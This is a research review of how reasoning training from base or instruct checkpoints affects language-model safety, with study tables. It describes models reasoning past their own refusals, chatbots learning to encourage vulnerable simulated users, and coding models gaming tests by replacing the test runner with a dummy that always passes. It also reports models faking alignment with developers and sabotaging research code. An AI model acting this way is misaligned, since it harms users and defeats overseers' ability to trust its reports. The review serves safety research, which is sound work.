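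| Prompts | Instruct vs base | DeepScaleR vs instruct | R1-Distill vs instruct | s1.1 vs instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | 13.4 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 294.3 |
| Moral questions, neutral | 8.6 | 19.3 | 26.6 | 409.6 |
| Toxicity, neutral | 23.4 | 345.7 | 357.4 | 474.2 |

s1.1 had the largest divergence on every set of prompts and some of the worst results, which fits the drift hypothesis. However, three reasoning models provide very little evidence for a correlation, especially when one is the parent of another. The paper gives no correlation coefficient and describes the analysis as diagnostic rather than causal. For DeepScaleR and R1-Distill, the divergence isn't drift in the ordinary sense, because neither started from the instruct model.

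Length also affects the result. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so small differences add up. If the two models differ by an average of 0.3 per token, the divergence is 9 for a 30-token answer and 300 for a 1,000-token one. A reasoning model that writes at length can therefore show a very large divergence even when its final answers have changed little. The following identity makes this explicit:

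KL(reasoning and answer) = KL(reasoning) + E[KL(answer, given the reasoning)]

A new style of reasoning increases the first term on the right, whether or not it makes the answer more harmful. High divergence is a good reason to test a model's safety, but it can't replace the test. To find out whether drift causes the safety losses, researchers could train one instruct model in several ways, save checkpoints, and see whether safety falls at the same divergence in every run.

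### Models that reason past their own refusals

The audit scored only final answers, so it couldn't show the reasoning behind harmful ones. Yong and Bach examined models' reasoning and found a pattern they call self-jailbreaking. A model trained on harmless mathematics, science or code identifies a request as harmful in its reasoning, then justifies complying anyway. When asked how to steal customers' card details, for example, it may assume that the user is a security professional testing a shop's defenses. Other models assumed that the question was hypothetical or educational, or speculated about legal exceptions.

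Yong and Bach tested nine reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. The original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, compared with 60–95% for the reasoning models. Between 20% and 60% of the reasoning models' harmful answers followed at least one self-jailbreaking sentence.

These rates are high partly because the scoring is strict. GPT-5 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and anything above 1 counted as harmful, including a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail. The researchers also limited the reasoning to 500 tokens, which may have cut off some models' reasoning before it led to a refusal.

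In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the model noted in its reasoning that the request was harmful or illegal. When asked directly, the models also classified 95–99% of the StrongREJECT requests as unsafe. That test contained no harmless requests, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The comments in the reasoning are therefore better evidence that the models still understood the harm.

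The nine models came from quite different training routes.

| Model | Reasoning training | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1 (7B, 14B and 32B) | SFT | Qwen2.5 instruct models |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT | Base models |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | SFT and RL | Phi-4-mini |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | RL | R1-Distill-Qwen |
| UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | RL | "Qwen3", version not specified |
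| rStar-Coder-Qwen3-0.6B | Unknown | Qwen3 |

Yong and Bach describe Nemotron and UniReason as trained only with RL, but Nemotron's parent had already learned to reason through SFT, and UniReason may have started from either a base or a chat model. So neither case shows that RL on a refusing instruct model causes self-jailbreaking. The evidence is much stronger for SFT, because the s1.1 models definitely started from instruct checkpoints that refused nearly all of these requests.

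### What changes inside the model

Yong and Bach then examined s1.1-7B's activations using two directions taken from its parent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first was a compliance direction. They found it much as Du and colleagues found refusal directions, but they compared the parent's own responses to 100 safety-related questions under two kinds of system prompt, one instructing it to help and the other to refuse.

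The second direction measures perceived harmfulness. It was found in the same way, using system prompts that made the parent model label requests as safe or unsafe. The two directions were nearly independent, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, so a model could in principle become more compliant without seeing a request as less harmful.

On the harmful requests, the parent's activations pointed strongly away from compliance, while those of s1.1-7B pointed strongly towards it. This gap was present at the last token of the request, before the model had written any reasoning. SFT had therefore made the model more inclined to comply from the start, and self-jailbreaking added to this effect.

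To measure the effect of the reasoning, the researchers stopped s1.1-7B whenever it wrote a self-jailbreaking sentence and had it rewrite the sentence until the self-jailbreaking was gone. Across 102 cases, the original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harmfulness score by 2.9. The rewritten sentences changed compliance by −0.2 and perceived harmfulness by 0.1. Everything before the sentence was identical in both versions, so this is good evidence that the rationalization shifts the model towards complying.

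Reversing the shift, by pushing the activations towards perceived harmfulness just after a self-jailbreaking sentence, also made s1.1-7B refuse more often, and stronger pushes produced more refusals. The knowledge needed to refuse was still in the model and could still affect its answers, which may be partly why a small amount of safety training was enough to restore refusals.

### Fifty safety examples

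Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from the same instruct model, adding 50 safety examples to the 1,000 reasoning examples. Each safety example showed a model reasoning about a request in light of written usage policies. The share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, and performance did not drop on MATH-500 or GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

The new model also resisted attacks better, though not as well as it resisted direct requests. Three known jailbreak methods succeeded 14–17% of the time, down from 85–92%. On WildJailbreak, a more varied collection of attacks, the rate fell from 90.7% to 19.7%. A similar experiment with Llama-3-8B gave rates of 8.1% on StrongREJECT and 24.6% on WildJailbreak. Using the full set of 1,000 safety examples lowered these only to 7.8% and 21.4%, so more of the same data did little against attacks. The examples contained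 only direct requests, and Yong and Bach suggest adding adversarial ones.

After the training, about 37% of the model's safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking in the reasoning, but the model refused anyway. Its compliance score had fallen, so these rationalizations were less likely to lead to a harmful answer. A developer who shows users the reasoning might still want to remove these passages.

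The safety examples made up about 5% of the training data, close to the 4% in Olmo 3's SFT data. They may have worked so well because the parent model could already refuse. Yong and Bach didn't repeat the Qwen experiment from the base checkpoint, so the experiment doesn't show whether 50 examples would be enough for a model trained from there. The main results also don't measure refusals of harmless requests, which could have increased.

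### Search training from both starting points

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Is Unsafe* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of base and instruct models as starting points, applying the same RL to both versions of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models learned to answer factual questions by alternating between reasoning and search queries. The reward depended on a correct answer and the right format, so nothing in the training concerned harmful requests.

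The researchers then gave each model 299 harmful requests. A judge model scored how firmly the tested model refused, how safe its answer was, and how safe its search queries were. The table shows these scores, from 0 to 100 (higher is safer), for models searching a local copy of Wikipedia. For each test in which a model searched first, the researchers ran several versions, and the table shows one of the most damaging.

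| Model and test | Qwen: refusal | Qwen: answer | Qwen: queries | Llama: refusal | Llama: answer | Llama: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model before RL | 91.8 | 92.5 | – | 96.2 | 96.9 | – |
| Instruct start after RL | 92.5 | 89.5 | 72.3 | 97.1 | 96.2 | 41.3 |
| Instruct start, one search before deciding | 71.8 | 65.4 | 22.7 | 74.0 | 73.2 | 12.6 |
| Instruct start, repeated searches before deciding | 61.7 | 50.9 | 34.8 | 68.8 | 59.0 | 34.8 |
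| Base start after RL | 38.5 | 42.7 | 10.7 | 31.0 | 39.9 | 4.8 |

RL left the instruct models' refusals of direct requests almost unchanged. In both model families, the models trained from base checkpoints refused far less firmly than the instruct models after the same RL. The study gives no scores for the base models before RL, so we can't calculate how much of their original refusal behavior they kept.

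Yang and colleagues report a KL coefficient of 0.001, as small as DeepSeek's, so the penalty probably did little to preserve the refusals. More likely, training on factual questions didn't change how the models began their replies to harmful requests.

The models refused harmful requests much less reliably when they searched before responding. Their first query then tended to repeat the harmful request, and the results gave them material for a harmful answer. Repeated searches lowered the refusal and answer scores further. Even so, the instruct-started models were safer in these tests than the base-started models were on ordinary direct requests.

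The models showed some of this weakness even without such pressure. The instruct-started Qwen model usually refused and then searched for something harmless, such as the legal consequences of a crime, but 18.7% of its queries were harmful. For Llama, 52.1% were harmful, though it made only 23 queries across all 299 requests.

RL caused only part of the drop. In a later version of the study, Yang and colleagues tested the original Qwen instruct model when it searched first. Its refusal score was 75.3 and its query score was 37.0, compared with about 72 and 23 for the RL model in the earlier tests. The gap is approximate because the two versions used different sets of requests. Still, it suggests that the instruct model's safety training covered search poorly even before RL, and that RL made the queries somewhat worse.

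The later version also added a penalty during RL whenever the model's activations before a query moved in a direction associated with harmful searches. This raised the query score to 39.7, about the same as the instruct model's. The refusal score stayed at about 74, so the penalty prevented the additional loss of safety from RL but did not make searching first as safe as answering directly.

### Why direct refusals are the safest inheritance

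s1.1-7B and the Qwen search model were both trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. s1.1-7B, trained with SFT on 1,000 reasoning examples, gave harmful answers to 80% of direct requests. The search model, trained with RL on factual questions, had a slightly higher refusal score than its parent. The two results don't isolate the effect of the training method, because the tasks, requests and judges also differed. They are consistent with the Qwen2.5 study by Cho and colleagues, in which RLVR also weakened refusals far less than SFT did.

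No comparable result exists for toxicity or bias, because the audit has no RL model that clearly started from the instruct model it is compared with. Instruct models also have less protection against toxicity and bias to begin with. Under neutral prompts, their toxicity scores ranged from 8.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 32.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When prompts pushed the models to stereotype a particular group, Qwen3-4B-Instruct never did, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct did 65% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did 79% of the time.

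A developer who starts RL from an instruct model can therefore expect the model to keep much of its ability to refuse plainly harmful questions. Low toxicity and resistance to bias depend heavily on which instruct model the developer chose, and safety in a new format such as search needs its own training and tests.

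## When the reward is flawed: does earlier safety training limit the damage?

The RL runs in the previous sections mostly rewarded correct answers, so any loss of safety was a side effect. A flawed reward can directly reinforce harmful behavior. For example, a coding environment may give full marks to a program that disables the tests, or users may give their highest ratings to a chatbot that encourages a bad decision. Reward hacking is when a model earns reward in a way its developer didn't intend.

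Safety training before RL might limit the damage from a flawed reward by making harmful behavior too rare for RL to reinforce. There is some evidence for this from one experiment, in which base models became far more exploitative than instruct models of the same size. But safety-trained models can also learn harmful behavior if it keeps being rewarded, and in the most direct test, their earlier training mainly slowed that learning.

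### Why RL may not find a rare behavior

On-policy RL trains a model only on answers the model itself has sampled. Even if a harmful answer would earn the highest reward, training can't reinforce it if the model never samples it. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) argue in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* that safety training therefore limits what RL can explore.

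Suppose a base model shows some harmful behavior in 1 of 10 answers and an instruct model in 1 of 10,000. A behavior with probability p appears at least once in n answers with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows this probability for a group of five answers and for 1,500 answers, the number that each model in the study gave to users who would reward harmful encouragement.

| | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
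|---|---|---|
| Chance of appearing in a group of five | 41% | 0.05% |
| Expected appearances in 1,500 answers | 150 | 0.15 |
| Chance of appearing at all in 1,500 answers | almost 100% | 14% |

In a run this short, the instruct model would probably never produce the behavior, so RL could not reinforce it.

Once the behavior has appeared, its rarity doesn't protect the model, because GRPO gives rare successes the largest advantages. If only one answer in a group of five were rewarded, its advantage would be +2.

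A low starting probability may then only delay the behavior. If training repeatedly doubled the odds of the behavior, the base model would reach 50% after about 3 doublings and the instruct model after about 13. The KL-penalized optimum discussed for Qwen2.5 also multiplies starting probabilities, so it can make a rare behavior common but can't produce one that starts at exactly zero probability.

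A longer run also gives rare behaviors more chances to appear. A run of 10,400 steps, the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, would sample about 5.3 million answers if each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each. A behavior with a 1 in 10,000 chance per answer would appear about 530 times if every question gave the model an opportunity for it.

The training method also affects how easily rare behavior enters the training data. Eshuijs and colleagues contrast GRPO with the method in an earlier study by Williams and colleagues, which collected 160 conversations per round and trained on the ten best and ten worst. A harmful strategy with a probability of 1 in 100 would appear in about 80% of those rounds, and a high reward would put it among the ten best. With GRPO, the same strategy would appear in only about 5% of groups of five.

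### Simulated therapy clients

Eshuijs and colleagues tested the argument by training chatbots on feedback from simulated users. In their therapy setting, the chatbot advises people with problems such as heavy drinking. Half of the users want a justification for the habit, and notes in the prompt describe them as easily persuaded. The other half are open to change. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct predicts how each user would rate the reply from 1 to 10, and that rating is the reward.

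This reward favors harmful encouragement, but replies that asked the user questions also tended to earn higher ratings, so a model could score well without encouraging anyone to drink.

The team trained 11 instruct models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen1.5, Gemma, Llama and Yi families. Each GRPO run lasted 300 steps, with two users per step and five answers per user. A separate judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored how strongly each reply encouraged the harmful behavior. The main measure was the exploitation gap, the average score for replies to vulnerable users minus the average for replies to other users. A large gap means the model learned to target vulnerable users.

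Larger instruct models generally had smaller gaps. To test whether size or earlier training was responsible, the team ran the same RL on two base models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B. Both developed large gaps, comparable to those of the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation.

This is good evidence that an instruct start can limit the damage from a flawed reward. The comparison holds size and model family constant, and the result is the same in two families. But it doesn't isolate the effect of refusal training, because the chat models had also learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A base model may be a worse therapist for reasons unrelated to safety. The comparison also uses the largest gap each model reached during training, so it doesn't show how much of the base models' exploitation existed before RL.

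### Where the protection is less certain

Eshuijs and colleagues tested base models only in the therapy setting. Their other two settings gave quite different results for the instruct models. In one, users asked a general chatbot for advice about a risky activity they hadn't tried, such as taking up smoking to stay thin. In the other, users asked political questions, and some wanted the chatbot to agree with their ideology.

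The table gives the rank correlation between each model property and the exploitation gap across the 11 instruct models. A positive number means models with more of the property exploited users more.

| Model property | Therapy | Risky advice | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |
| General capability | −0.63 | +0.90 | +0.76 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
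| Resistance to jailbreaks | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.21 |

Larger models were safer in therapy but more exploitative in the other two settings. To investigate, the team gradually made the risky-advice setting more like therapy. Describing the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and exploitation. The correlations came close to those in therapy only after the team also added explicit notes about vulnerable users and removed differences in users' writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to a clear warning that a user is vulnerable, but they are also better at detecting from a message's tone that the user wants approval.

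An instruct model's greater skill could therefore help it exploit users when the prompt contains no such warning. There are no base-model runs in the other two settings, so we don't know whether chat training would still be an advantage there.

In this study, how well a model resisted jailbreaks before RL had almost no relationship with how much it exploited users afterwards. A low unsafe rate, which is a closely related measure, may be a good reason to trust a model with harmful requests, but it may not predict what the model will learn from flawed feedback.

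The models' initial behavior did not reliably predict their later behavior either. The 4B, 7B and 14B Qwen chat models all started therapy training with a gap of zero. The 4B model would have looked well protected if training had stopped after 150 steps, because its gap stayed at zero for roughly half of the run. The gap then rose sharply and finished above those of the 0.5B and 1.8B models.

The team also measured the probability each model assigned to harmful answers relative to safe ones before RL. Within a family, more capable models generally assigned harmful answers a lower relative probability in all three settings, yet in two of those settings they became more exploitative. This is evidence against the simplest form of the exploration argument, which predicts less exploitation wherever harmful answers start out less likely. The therapy result shows that chat training helped, but the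 low probability of sampling harmful answers may not be the only reason.

### Removing only the safety data

OpenAI compared models that differed more specifically in safety training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations.

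Researchers ran RL on the ordinary safety-trained version of OpenAI o3-mini, a reasoning model, and on a "helpful-only" version that had gone through similar post-training without any safety data. Each run used 6,000 prompts from one of four areas: coding, health, law or car maintenance. A grader model rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice, while control runs rewarded good answers.

The team then asked 44 unrelated questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Both versions scored 0% before RL, and the control models, which were rewarded for good answers, never became misaligned. Rewarding bad answers produced significant misalignment in many of the areas, and substantially more in the helpful-only models. Some of the trained models adopted a new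 persona in their reasoning, such as a "bad boy".

Both versions started at 0% on the test questions, so those results couldn't be used to predict that one would deteriorate more than the other. The safety data evidently made some difference that these questions didn't detect.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The safety-trained model's health run collapsed and the model never learned to earn a high reward, so its lack of misalignment in that area is weak evidence about the effect of safety training. Training also made many models incoherent, and the team reported the last checkpoint that stayed below a fixed limit on incoherent answers. The models in each comparison may therefore have had different amounts of RL.

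Wang and colleagues did not see the same pattern with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained ordinary and helpful-only versions of GPT-4o on examples of bad advice, and both became misaligned to a similar degree. They suggest that a model's initial behavior matters more in RL because RL trains on the model's own answers, whereas SFT supplies the bad answers directly. This fits the exploration argument, although the SFT and RL experiments also used different models.

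Helpful-only models differ from base models. The helpful-only o3-mini had already learned to follow instructions and reason at length, and it still refused some requests. Developers had also actively discouraged the helpful-only GPT-4o from refusing by rewarding it for answering every request. A base model has had neither kind of training, and some base models refuse most direct harmful requests.

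The experiment is therefore a better test of safety data than a comparison between base and instruct models, which differ in many other ways. But it doesn't show how a base model would respond to the same reward. A base model might sample bad advice more often because it is less accurate, or it might have no settled character for the training to change.

### Adding more safety training before a harmful reward

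If some safety training helps, more might help more. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (November 2026) tested this in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They started from gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model that OpenAI had already trained to refuse harmful requests, and trained it further on a written constitution. The constitution's rules included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation.

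This character training had three stages. The model first learned from synthetic documents about the rules, then from SFT on answers that followed them. The last stage was 60 steps of RL, in which a judge model rewarded answers consistent with the constitution.

The team then used RL to reward the opposite behavior. They rewrote harmful requests as mathematics problems, rewarded the model for answering them fully, and penalized it for answering the same requests in their original form. The table gives the share of rewritten requests in a separate test set that received a seriously harmful answer.

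| Model and reward | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 8.1% | 82% | 92% |
| Character-trained | at most 1.4% | 51–71% | 85–91% |
| Character-trained, constitution still rewarded on other prompts | at most 1.4% | 16–32% | 57–73% |

Character training slowed the rise in harmful behavior but didn't prevent it. By step 120, the character-trained models were almost as harmful as gpt-oss-20b. Continuing to reward adherence to the constitution on other prompts delayed the rise longer, but harmful answers were still becoming more common when training ended.

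The delay was also shorter than the starting rates would suggest. In the first 60 steps, gpt-oss-20b's odds of answering harmfully rose about 51-fold. The same increase in odds would take a model from 1.4% to about 42%, but the character-trained models averaged 60%. One likely reason is that GRPO gives rare successes the largest advantages. Another is that gpt-oss-20b was approaching its maximum.

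Khursheed and colleagues ran this harmful RL on two versions of the model, one taken after SFT and one after the constitution RL. Both ended up about equally harmful, so the extra stage of RL for good behavior gave no clear additional protection against a reward for bad behavior. This may be because SFT had already brought the rate close to zero, leaving little for the constitution RL to improve.

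The rule against harm also made little difference. A model trained on a constitution without that rule reached 58.7% after 60 steps, within the range of averages (55.0% to 64.3%) for models trained on the three constitutions that included it. The delay must have come from some other part of the character training.

Another run is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the exploration argument. Before each harmful request, the researchers added a paragraph in which the user claimed to be one of the model's graders. Before the run, gpt-oss-20b gave no harmful answers to the 313 test requests, with or without this paragraph. After 150 steps of RL, it gave harmful answers to 96% of them with the paragraph and fewer than 1% without it.

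Even with a result of zero in 313, the true rate could be nearly 1%. Each training step sampled 256 answers to harmful requests with the paragraph, so at a rate of 1%, two or three of them would be harmful. The reward also gave partial credit for incomplete help, which could lead the model gradually from refusing to answering in full. A behavior that doesn't appear in a safety test can therefore still be common enough for RL to reinforce.

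Earlier training did more to limit the spread of bad behavior. After the harmful RL, gpt-oss-20b lied more often on an honesty test, while the character-trained models lied only slightly more. This resembles the o3-mini result, in which safety data reduced misalignment outside the area the reward covered. The protection was incomplete, since every model took more harmful actions in simulated office tasks.

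All of these models started from the same safety-trained release, so the study compares different amounts of safety training rather than base and instruct models. Its reward was also deliberately extreme, because half of the prompts in each step contained the rewritten form. An accidental flaw would usually reward harm less consistently, which could prolong the delay.

### Models that learn to cheat on coding tasks

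Reward hacking in coding is a more realistic case, because developers already use coding tasks for reasoning RL and the tests for those tasks often have loopholes. In the best-known study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic started from a base model. They taught it about possible hacks, through synthetic documents or in the prompt, and then ran RL on coding environments from Anthropic's own training.

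The model learned to cheat, and its bad behavior spread well beyond coding. It pretended to share its developers' goals, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage the study's own code. Anthropic did not report a comparable run that started from a safety-trained model, so we can't tell whether starting from an instruct model would have prevented this.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a replication at the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained Olmo 3 models from the end of pretraining and GPT-OSS models from OpenAI's safety-trained releases. Before RL, all the models were trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing three hacks and received a short round of instruction tuning. When the prompt didn't mention the hacks, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did.

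The exploration argument seems to explain this, but the two families differ in much more than safety training. The GPT-OSS models did learn to cheat when the prompt described the hacks, even though it included an instruction not to use them. Even with the Olmo models, the researchers had to encourage exploration by sampling more answers per problem and loosening the clipping rule so that unlikely answers could gain probability faster.

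Golechha and colleagues also trained Olmo models that had already been through instruction SFT, which allows a rough comparison within one model family. The table shows average misalignment across six tests after the models had learned to cheat. The figures for the instruct start come from runs the researchers selected as most misaligned.

| Model | Instruct start, hacks described in prompt | Pretrained start, hacks described in documents |
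|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | 4.0%, 4.3% | 10.0%, 12.8% |
| Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 5.7%, 6.3% |

The 7B model did worse from the pretrained start, while the 32B model did about equally badly from both starts. Most of the difference at 7B comes from one test, in which the model can frame a colleague. In one run, the model did so 65% of the time, and without that test the run's average would fall from 12.8% to 2.4%. The models also learned about the hacks in different ways, so the starting checkpoint may not explain the difference.

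GPT-OSS-120B failed to discover those hacks, but it can discover others. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained it on a more varied set of coding environments, without any documents or hints, and it readily found ways to cheat. In one case, it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Whether a safety-trained model finds a hack therefore depends heavily on the environment.

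They also trained Kimi K2.5, a released model from Moonshot AI. Kimi was less likely to cheat at the start, was harder to train into cheating, and never found the hacks in one set of bug-fixing tasks. This fits the exploration argument, but Yudelson and Ivanov also had trouble finding good training settings for Kimi.

Neither model showed new misalignment beyond reward hacking, though both became broadly misaligned when the researchers used SFT on bad examples instead. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o and o3-mini to cheat on real coding problems, both models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, although they became more deceptive in other tests.

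It is unclear whether safety training keeps models that learn to cheat from also becoming malicious. The studies that produced broad misalignment from pretrained models first trained those models on documents about reward hacking. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that these documents may lead a model to associate cheating with a malicious character. A run from a base model without documents or hints would help show whether the misalignment comes from the documents or from the lack of safety training.

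Anthropic also tested whether safety training after the flawed RL could repair its model. RL from human feedback on ordinary chat prompts restored good behavior in chat-like tests, but the model remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where it acts through tools over many steps. A developer who tested the model only in conversation could therefore miss that it was still unsafe as an agent. Safety training on more varied prompts was effective.

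## How much safety training is needed afterwards

Starting from an instruct model might reduce the amount of safety training needed after reasoning training, because the model has already learned to refuse once. No published study appears to have tested this by comparing reasoning models trained from the base and instruct versions of the same model. Several groups have added safety training to individual reasoning models, and a thousand examples were often enough to stop most harmful answers to direct requests. Many of these models then refused harmless questions too, and some reasoned much worse.

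### The quantity to measure

The amount of safety training needed, N(u), is the smallest number of safety examples that brings a model's unsafe rate down to a target u. For RL, N(u) could count training steps instead. Safety training can reduce reasoning accuracy, a loss known as the safety tax, and can make the model refuse more harmless requests. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as max(0, A₀ − A₁), where A₀ and A₁ are the model's reasoning scores before and after safety training. The tax is therefore zero if the model's reasoning improves.

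Most repair studies test only one amount of data, which gives only an upper limit on N(u). If 1,000 examples bring a model to u = 5%, 100 might have been enough.

To measure N(u) for both starts, an experimenter would take a matched pair of models after the same reasoning RL and train fresh copies of each on 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 safety examples, recording the unsafe rate, reasoning accuracy and over-refusal each time. The curves would show how many more examples the base-started model needs to reach a given unsafe rate, and how the safety training affects each model's reasoning accuracy and over-refusal.

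Earlier papers have done parts of this experiment. *Intern-S1* took base and instruct versions through the same later training, but compared only their capabilities. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) applied the same DPO safety training to three instruct models and to versions of them stripped of their refusals. The original models had little left to gain. After standard DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered none of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 6.7% of those in SORRY-Bench. That study did not include reasoning RL. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) trained an instruct model to reason about safety, and left testing starting models that lack safety training to future work.

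### Repairing models that began from base checkpoints

*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) made five of DeepSeek's distilled models safer with 1,000 training examples. All five descend from base checkpoints.

1. They collected about 41,000 harmful requests from 18 sources, sorted them into eight categories and wrote a safety policy for each category.
2. DeepSeek-R1 received each request with the relevant policy and wrote out its reasoning and an answer.
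3. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 earned full marks on all three.
4. The team cut these to 1,000 while keeping a balance of categories and sources.

The finished examples leave out the policy, so the model has to learn to recall it while reasoning. The table shows average unsafe rates on four sets of harmful requests (one made up of jailbreaks) and average accuracy on five reasoning tests. The last column gives results for the instruct model of the same family and size.

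| Distilled model | Unsafe rate | Reasoning accuracy | Unsafe rate, instruct sibling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 64.2% → 9.7% | 44.2% → 43.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 54.6% → 6.7% | 60.4% → 57.4% | 19.3% |
| Llama 8B | 44.3% → 5.4% | 56.3% → 55.2% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 35.5% → 4.4% | 70.2% → 68.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 31.6% → 3.9% | 74.8% → 76.1% | 12.0% |

Safety training after reinforcement learning lowered the unsafe rate by an average of 40 percentage points and reasoning accuracy by 1.1 points. Every model that received it also ended up safer than its instruct counterpart, so starting from a base model does not prevent a low final unsafe rate.

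The team then trained the three smaller instruct siblings on the same 1,000 examples. Their unsafe rates fell to 5.9% at 1.5B, 6.2% at 7B and 8.6% at 8B, close to the distilled models' 9.7%, 6.7% and 5.4%, even though the distilled models had started about 30 to 45 points worse. This is the closest to a matched comparison, but the instruct siblings had no reasoning training, and the two groups might still differ after training on only 50 examples.

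The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. Training on SafeChain, an earlier set of 40,000 safety examples with reasoning, only lowered the 7B distilled model's unsafe rate to 29.4%. Training on the thousand STAR-1 examples with the highest GPT-4o scores lowered it to 6.7%, while a thousand with lower scores lowered it to 16.1%. N(u) therefore depends on the dataset as well as the model.

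These results may not carry over to a model like R1-Zero. The distilled models' SFT data probably included some refusals, so STAR-1 may have strengthened a tendency to refuse that they already had. A model whose only post-training was RL on mathematics and code could need more safety training.

In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the same five distilled models on 15,000 examples. To generate them, they gave DeepSeek-R1 10,000 direct harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreaks, told it to refuse when it noticed a clear risk, and kept only explicit refusals. They had seen that R1 often mentions the danger in its reasoning and then complies, so they expected it to need little more than being told what to do.

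After training, all five models scored zero for harmful compliance on the direct requests in StrongREJECT. Some attacks still worked. Against PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request, the 32B model's harmfulness score fell from 0.73 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model still fully answered 31.8% of harmful requests taken from real ChatGPT conversations, down from 49.8%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training did not compromise reasoning, and the overall average score rose for four of the five models. That average includes TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness on which every model improved. On the other four tests, which cover mathematics, science and coding, four of the five models scored slightly lower, and the average change was a small loss of 0.7 points.

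### The safety tax on models that began from instruct checkpoints

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the term "safety tax", found a much larger loss of reasoning ability from safety training. Its main test used s1.1-32B, which started from a Qwen instruct model, and compared two sets of 1,000 examples meant to restore its safety. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful request with the same short piece of reasoning and an immediate refusal. The other set was a sample from SafeChain, whose examples contain long reasoning. The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful requests from BeaverTails that the model answered harmfully.

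| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training raised the harmful score from 16.7 to 60.4, similar to the increase Cho and colleagues measured for the same kind of model. DirectRefusal then removed almost all harmful answers, but average accuracy fell by 30.9 points and ended below that of the original instruct model, so a developer would do better to skip reasoning training than to accept this result. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points, but it left the harmful score nearly twice as high as before reasoning training.

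Huang and colleagues repeated the test on LIMO-32B and DeepSeek's 32B distilled model. DirectRefusal again cut the harmful score, from 29.5 to 1.2 for LIMO and from 50.7 to 6.3 for the DeepSeek model, but lowered both GPQA scores by about 15 points. SafeChain helped neither model much. LIMO's harmful score rose slightly, to 30.5, and its GPQA score fell by 8 points.

The paper treats the instruct model as the starting point for all three models. This is correct for s1.1-32B, but DeepSeek's 32B distilled model was trained from a base checkpoint, so the difference between 16.7 and 50.7 is between two models derived from the same base. The paper's statement is the only evidence that LIMO started from the instruct model. The repair results are unaffected, because each compares the same model before and after repair.

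### Why the tax varies so much

The safety tax may depend less on the starting checkpoint than on how much the safety training changes the weights. Three groups trained on the same 1,000 STAR-1 examples for five passes, but used different learning rates, which set the size of each update.

| Study | Repaired model | Learning rate | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | 0.00005 | 81.4% → 54.3% | 39.9% → 31.3% |
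| Wang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.00001 | 86.2% → 87.4% | 46.0% → 41.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.000005 | 92.0% → 91.8% | 49.2% → 47.5% |

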